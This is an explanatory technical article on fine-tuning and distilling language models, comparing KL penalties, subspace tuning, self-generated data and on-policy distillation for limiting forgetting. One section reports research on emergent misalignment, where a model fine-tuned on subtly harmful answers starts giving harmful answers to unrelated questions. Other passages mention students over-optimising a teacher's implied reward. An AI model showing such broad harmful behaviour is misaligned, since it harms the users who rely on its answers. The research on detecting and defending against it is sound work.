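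Chavan and colleagues restrict the direction of the updates instead. Any weight matrix is a sum of components, each of which detects one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output with some strength. Their method, subspace tuning, computes an ordinary update and then removes every part that involves a pattern from the strongest 99% of components. Ordinary SFT on questions about company finances cut the 8-billion-parameter model's average on the older tests from 81 to 24. With subspace tuning, the average was 82, and the new-task score was slightly higher than with ordinary SFT. Across their experiments, the method reduced KL divergence from the original model on general text by a factor of two to four.

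### Text the model writes itself

Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words should remove much of the unnecessary divergence. In the experiments by Chavan and colleagues, the average score on the older tests across four subjects was 81 before training, 38 after ordinary SFT, and 60 after training on rewritten demonstrations, so rewriting recovered about half the loss. Rewriting was unreliable in the news experiment, where Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score fell from 85% to 76% after training on the original documents and to 50% after training on the model's own rephrasings.

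Answers from the initial model also become outdated as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. This still caused severe forgetting, with a drop of 35 points in one case. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass, the model reached about the same target score as with outside demonstrations, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself. Refreshing the data once per pass takes much less computation than sampling at every step, and it seems to bring most of the benefit.

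### Adding a KL term

A developer can also put the reference back into the loss. With a forward-KL term, β · KL(π_ref‖π), the loss has an exact minimum:

π = (d + β · π_ref) / (1 + β)

This is the same target as mixing β samples from the reference into the data for every demonstration. With a reverse-KL term the answer depends on how surprising the demonstration is. Suppose the demonstrations always use one token at some position. At β = 0.1, its best probability is:

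| Reference's probability | Forward-KL term | Reverse-KL term |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 99.98% |
| One in a million | 91% | 69% |

The reverse KL term hardly affects tokens to which the reference model gives a reasonable probability, but it strongly penalizes raising the probability of tokens to which the reference gives almost none. Both the forward and reverse terms are usually computed only on the demonstration text, so they limit drift on other prompts indirectly, through the shared weights.

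Riemer and colleagues added a reverse-KL term to their LoRA training. The table gives averages over four model sizes, with new-task progress measured by similarity to the expected answers:

| β | Points lost on general tests | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The smallest penalty nearly halved forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. Larger penalties prevented almost all forgetting but also limited learning. Adding one passage of ordinary web text for each training example, with β at 0.001, reduced forgetting to 2.8 points and kept the full gain on the new task. The web text probably helps because it covers material that the demonstrations leave out.

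Chavan and colleagues found almost the opposite with Qwen3-8B. On the finance task, the average score on older tests was 23.6 without a penalty, 23.2 at β = 0.001 and 10.6 at β = 0.1, and the strongest penalty also lowered the new-task score from 73% to 66%. On science, no value of β raised the average above 64, compared with 78 before training. A penalty that only restrained the model shouldn't make forgetting worse, so the strongest setting may have disrupted training. The tasks also differ greatly, since Riemer and colleagues trained on short texts, while these demonstrations were long chains of reasoning by other models. A penalty computed on those chains has far more change to counteract.

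Other results fall between these. In the news experiment, a KL term almost eliminated the drop in mathematics performance for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but did little for the 7-billion-parameter one. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a forward-KL term while teaching a model recent news. At β = 0.1 the model learned about as much as with ordinary SFT, but at 0.3 or more it learned substantially less. The formula above predicts this, since β = 0.1 puts only 9% of the weight on the reference and β = 1 puts half. A KL term is therefore worth trying, but only alongside tests of the model's old skills, because a coefficient that protects one model can fail with another.

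### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

A KL term has worked more consistently against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. After training on the legal answers, the model gave misaligned responses to 25% of general questions. Adding a KL term with a coefficient of 0.1 lowered this to 2%. The KL term reduced misalignment by about 90% on all four datasets and also made the answers more coherent.

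The same KL term also reduced what the model learned in the narrow field, where harmful legal answers to legal questions fell from 23% to 9%. This may be welcome when the training data is harmful, but a KL term also restrains useful changes. On algebra problems with redefined symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication, ordinary fine-tuning reached scores of 30% to 38%, while the model trained with the KL term scored at most 1%. A strong reverse-KL term would have this effect, because the reference model assigns almost no probability to the correct answers. The term did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little ability, and the score rose from 42% to 45%.

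Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing in about 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. This reduced misaligned answers by 94% on average and still let the model learn the redefined symbols. They also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the KL defence fragile because a small amount of further training without the penalty made the misbehaviour spread again.

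## Learning from a teacher model

Many of the demonstrations in the previous section came from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1. Training a student model on a teacher's demonstrations is the simplest way to distil the teacher into the student. A developer who can run the teacher can also compute the probability it gives to any token in any text, including text the student wrote. The student can then learn from its own responses, using these probabilities instead of a reward model. The choice of teacher largely determines how far the student moves from its reference.

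### Text from the teacher or from the student

In off-policy distillation, the teacher T generates responses and the student π learns to make them more likely. This is supervised fine-tuning on data from the teacher, so it minimises KL(T‖π). If the teacher's probabilities are available, the loss can compare the two models' full next-token distributions, which gives the same minimum with less noise.

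The student then learns only how to continue text that the teacher would write. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its training hasn't covered what comes next, and its errors can compound over a long response. On-policy distillation trains on the student's own text instead:

1. Sample responses from the student.
2. Run the teacher over the same tokens and record the log-probability it gives each one.
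3. Set each token's advantage to ln T − ln π.
4. Update the student as in reinforcement learning.

The total advantage averages −KL(π‖T) over the student's own samples, so this method minimises the reverse KL to the teacher. In the two-response example, suppose the student starts as the reference, with probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the teacher assigns them 0.351 and 0.649. The advantages start at −0.82 for A and +1.18 for B, and both reach zero when the student matches the teacher.

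Most implementations score each token only by its own log-ratio, not by its effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives an example in which a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning receive large penalties, but the wrong final answer receives almost none because it is predictable from the preceding text.

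Researchers had described the method by 2023, but the 2025 article provided open code and compute figures. In a codebase that already has a KL penalty, implementing the method can take a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME competition after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating a trend to two million prompts, Thinking Machines Lab estimated that further fine-tuning would need 9 times as much compute to reach that score, or 30 times if the teacher first had to write the data. By September 2026, *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had described the token-by-token version as widely adopted in leading developers' training pipelines.

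### A reward with β fixed at 1

The reverse KL to the teacher is the average of ln π − ln T over the student's samples. Adding and subtracting ln π_ref gives

KL(π‖T) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[ln(T/π_ref)]

Minimising the left-hand side is therefore the same as maximising

E_π[ln(T/π_ref)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning beyond Teacher* that this is penalised reinforcement learning with ln(T/π_ref) as the reward and β fixed at 1. The identity holds for any reference model that gives every response nonzero probability, because the reference cancels out.

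A β of 1 looks like a very strong penalty next to published coefficients of 0.05 or less, but here too the scale of the reward matters. Suppose the teacher is the tilted distribution for a reward r and a coefficient β_T. Then, by the same rearrangement as in DPO,

ln(T/π_ref) = r/β_T − ln Z

The student's reward is the original reward r divided by the teacher's coefficient β_T, so its objective has the same solution as training on r with that coefficient. A student that matches the teacher perfectly ends up as far from the reference model as the teacher is.

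To lead the student less far or further, a developer can multiply the log-ratio by a number λ, which is equivalent to setting β to 1/λ. The best policy becomes

π ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) · T^λ

This is the same mixture as in decoding-time realignment, except that training puts it into the student's weights. For the teacher in the two-response example, which is the tilted distribution at β_T = 0.5, the results are:

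| λ | Equivalent β on the original reward | Success rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 75% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 83% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |

*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the mixture for one token at a time, with a separate normalising constant at each position. As in decoding-time realignment, the result is approximate for whole responses, except at λ = 1, where every constant is 1.

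Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student. They made the teachers by training copies of it with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on code. Values of λ between 0 and 1 gave accuracy and response lengths between those of the original student and the teacher. In mathematics, the original student averaged 15.4% and the teacher 46.0%. The trained student averaged 46.5% with λ = 1 and 48.0% with λ = 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%, less than the student reached with λ = 1.25.

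At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens whose log-ratios were misleadingly large, which would mean it was over-optimising the teacher's implied reward. Responses also kept getting longer as λ grew.

### Separating what the teacher learned from what it is

The reference cancels at λ = 1, but at other values the choice of reference matters, particularly when the teacher is larger than the student. The log-ratio of a large teacher to a small student's starting point combines what the teacher gained from reinforcement learning with every difference between the two pretrained models. Yang and colleagues got better results at λ = 1.25 when they measured the log-ratio from the teacher's own starting point, T_base. This requires access to that checkpoint and more compute.

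*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) takes the reward entirely from ln(T/T_base), where T is the teacher and T_base is the model it was trained from. If an equally weighted KL penalty also keeps the student close to its own starting point, π_ref, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · T/T_base, so the student applies the teacher's changes to its own probabilities instead of copying the teacher's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this approach to train a strong student with a weaker teacher, and interprets the log-ratio as the teacher's implied reward, as in DPO.

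The teacher's distance from its starting point affects the first updates as well as the final policy. When the student equals the reference, the penalty's gradient is zero and the ln Z term averages out, so for an ideal teacher the first distillation gradient is the reinforcement learning gradient multiplied by 1/β_T. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) calculates that if rewards are standardised, a gap of 0.02 to 0.30 nats per token between base and teacher corresponds to a factor of about 0.2 to 0.8, which shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Thinking Machines Lab nevertheless found that distillation recovered the result of a reinforcement learning run in 7 to 10 times fewer steps, probably because scoring every token makes the gradient much less noisy.

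### A teacher is also a proxy

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" in the limited sense that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's text, though the text may still be wrong. Bao and colleagues tested how far a student can usefully follow its teacher, using 25 pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning.

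At first, accuracy rose almost linearly with the square root of the student's KL from its own starting point. A linear fit explained 93% to 99% of the variation in the first 30 checkpoints of each run. This is expected for small updates, because KL grows with the square of their size. The 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy peaked at 0.08 to 0.10 nats per token, depending on the teacher. After the initial rise, some runs kept improving slowly, some levelled off and some got worse. Wherever accuracy fell, the reward from the teacher kept rising, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation.

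The clearest declines came with the smallest teachers. At its peak, every student with a weaker teacher outscored that teacher, and the best 14-billion-parameter student of the weakest teacher reached 77.7%. But a student that matched its teacher perfectly would have the same score, so further imitation must eventually remove this lead. A larger teacher sometimes led to a lower peak. The smallest student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

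The student's mistakes can also make the teacher's scores less useful. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it often failed. Its KL to the teacher fell throughout, but its AIME accuracy changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points in three runs. They argue that once a solution contains an error, the teacher predicts how such a solution would continue, which may reinforce the error. The evidence is thin, since the test has 30 problems and the untrained student's score varied between 40% and 47%. In a different setting, where training was not restricted to problems the student often failed, the same code raised a weaker student's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%.

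Agents face a worse version of this problem, because a bad action changes what they observe next. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) sometimes replace the student's whole turn with one from the teacher. They do this with probability s/(1 + s), where s is the average k3 estimate over the turn in nats per token, so the probability is 20% at s = 0.25. They reweight the teacher's tokens so that the loss still estimates the reverse KL. Their method outperformed earlier distillation methods on every test, with the largest gains on long tasks.

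### What students inherit

The teacher also affects what the student forgets. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and seven others, covering areas such as general knowledge and instruction following. They compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and on-policy distillation from four kinds of teacher:

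- the final model from the fine-tuning run
- the final model from the reinforcement learning run
- a larger base model
- the student's own base model, with the solution in its prompt.

These are the changes in Qwen3-8B's accuracy, in percentage points, and in its predictions (drift), in hundredths of a nat.

| Training | Mathematics | Other tasks | Drift on mathematics | Drift elsewhere | Ratio |
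|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +16.0 | −2.8 | 6.92 | 2.95 | 0.43 |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.1 | +0.8 | 3.46 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Distilled from the fine-tuned model | +13.0 | −4.1 | 6.67 | 2.57 | 0.39 |
| Distilled from the reinforcement learning model | +14.2 | +0.8 | 3.79 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Distilled from a 14-billion-parameter base model | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
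| Distilled from itself with the solution | −3.0 | −0.1 | 3.28 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The students of the fine-tuned model and the reinforcement learning model had the same starting point, prompts and settings, and both trained only on text they generated themselves. The fine-tuned model's student forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning did, while the other student forgot nothing on average. On-policy sampling is therefore not enough to protect old skills if the teacher has already lost them. The comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is less controlled, because fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that forgetting increases with the learning rate whether the teacher or the student writes the text.

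The ratio in the last column is drift on the other tasks divided by drift on mathematics. Xu and colleagues measured both on a fixed set of texts, using Jensen–Shannon rather than KL divergence from the base model. A low ratio means training changed the model mainly on mathematics, as intended.

These results qualify the relation in *RL's Razor*, which predicts forgetting from KL on the new task alone. The student of the larger base model drifted only about a sixth as far on mathematics as the reinforcement learning model did, so the relation would predict less forgetting for the student. But the student drifted more than twice as far on the other tasks, and it lost a point while the reinforcement learning model gained. Across all the methods, drift on the other tasks correlated more consistently with forgetting than drift on mathematics did. To measure that drift, though, a developer must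 choose prompts for the skills that might be at risk.

The ratio alone doesn't predict forgetting, because a high ratio does little damage when the total drift is small. When Qwen3-4B learned from the 14-billion-parameter base model, its ratio was 0.71 and its score on other tasks rose by 0.2 points. After fine-tuning, its ratio was lower, at 0.39, but its score on other tasks fell by 2.9 points.

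A larger base model differs from the student in many ways that have nothing to do with mathematics, and the student can pick up those differences. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained the larger model on mathematics, then taught Qwen3-4B with either its full probabilities or only the changes that training had made to them, much as in delta distillation. When the larger model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, using only the changes meant that scores on other tasks fell by 0.9 points instead of 1.9, with almost the same gain in mathematics. When it was trained with reinforcement learning, those scores fell by about 0.2 points either way.

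Some of what students learn from a teacher is just style. The fine-tuned teachers had learned to open responses with words like "Okay" and "Alright", which were not among the base student's 16 most likely first tokens. Ignoring the teacher's score for the first token raised the student's final mathematics accuracy by 3.4 points on average.

### An earlier checkpoint as the teacher

If the teacher is the reference model, ln(T/π_ref) is zero everywhere, and only the KL penalty remains. Training then moves the student back towards the reference on whatever prompts the developer chooses.

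Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to restore a chat model's instruction following after training it on company documents. Fine-tuning on a mix of 70% documents and 30% chat raised the model's score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original model as the teacher, using only chat prompts, brought instruction following back to 83%. The document score also rose, to 41%, even though the teacher had not been trained on the documents.

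Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own samples didn't preserve its behaviour in the same way. In another test, it lowered instruction following at every practical learning rate. Each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so even the first updates change the model and make the saved samples outdated. On-policy distillation can correct these errors because it draws new samples and keeps the target fixed.

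### A teacher that has seen the answer

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The student's prompt contains only the problem. This method provides a score for every token without requiring a stronger model.

*Denser ≠ Better* compares one such method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), with GRPO. Training on mathematics raised a model's AIME score from 32.7% to 56.4% with SDPO and to 44.7% with GRPO. The researchers then trained both models on science, then tool use, then coding. By the end, the SDPO model had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics and to 9.9% on tool use, where the untrained model scored 48.9%. The GRPO model finished above the untrained model in every category.

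A teacher model that is given one solution to a problem favours that solution's method and wording, even when other solutions are equally correct. A student trained to match the teacher learns the same preferences, so it moves further from the reference model than it needs to in order to reach its success rate. The same thing happens when a model is trained on demonstrations that all solve a problem with a diagram.

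How much this matters seems to depend on the training. In OPDArena, where training covered a single subject, self-distillation caused almost no forgetting, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score. The collapse in *Denser ≠ Better* came from training on several subjects in succession.

The teacher's update schedule also affects the results. A frozen teacher becomes outdated as the student improves, while one that follows the student closely can pass the student's latest errors back to it. In the mathematics runs, a frozen teacher gave an average score of 71.9% on five tests. Moving the teacher 5% of the way to the student at every step gave 65.3%, and replacing it with a copy of the student every ten steps gave 72.9%.

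### Which direction of KL to use

The usual derivations use the teacher's text for forward KL and the student's text for reverse KL, but at the level of single tokens, a developer can use either KL direction with either source of text. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, tested all four combinations to see which choice makes students' outputs less varied. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with three larger teachers.

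Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. On-policy sampling raised entropy slightly, but the KL direction had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy often seen after on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from the reverse KL usually used with it. Each curve came from a single run, but all of them showed the same pattern.

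For forward KL, they also prove an exact relation. A language model turns a score for each token into a probability, and multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 makes its predictions sharper. At a minimum of the loss, such a change can't help, which requires the average of ln π to be the same over the teacher's tokens as over the student's. It follows that

H(π) = H(T) + KL(T‖π)

where each term is an average over the training text. A student that can't fully match its teacher thus ends up more random than the teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains. Reverse KL has no such guarantee, though it usually makes the student less random. If the student can match the teacher and starts close to it, the direction hardly matters.

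*OPD Before RL* (2026) also reports higher entropy and better scores with forward KL on student-written text, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of KL direction. Its reverse-KL version puts the k3 estimator in the loss, and Tang and Munos showed that the average gradient of k3 used this way is the gradient of the forward KL. The difference in results may come from noise in k3 or from the forward version's use of many tokens at each position.

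The direction of the KL divergence matters most in self-distillation, where the teacher changes with the student. The teacher's outputs are already less varied because it sees the solution. Reverse KL narrows the student's outputs further, and the next teacher is then updated from that student. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed with reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the current student. A divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL prevented the collapse when the teacher moved 5% of the way to the student at each update. The same rate did badly in *Denser ≠ Better*, where entropy rose late in training, so a rate that is stable on one task may not be stable on another.
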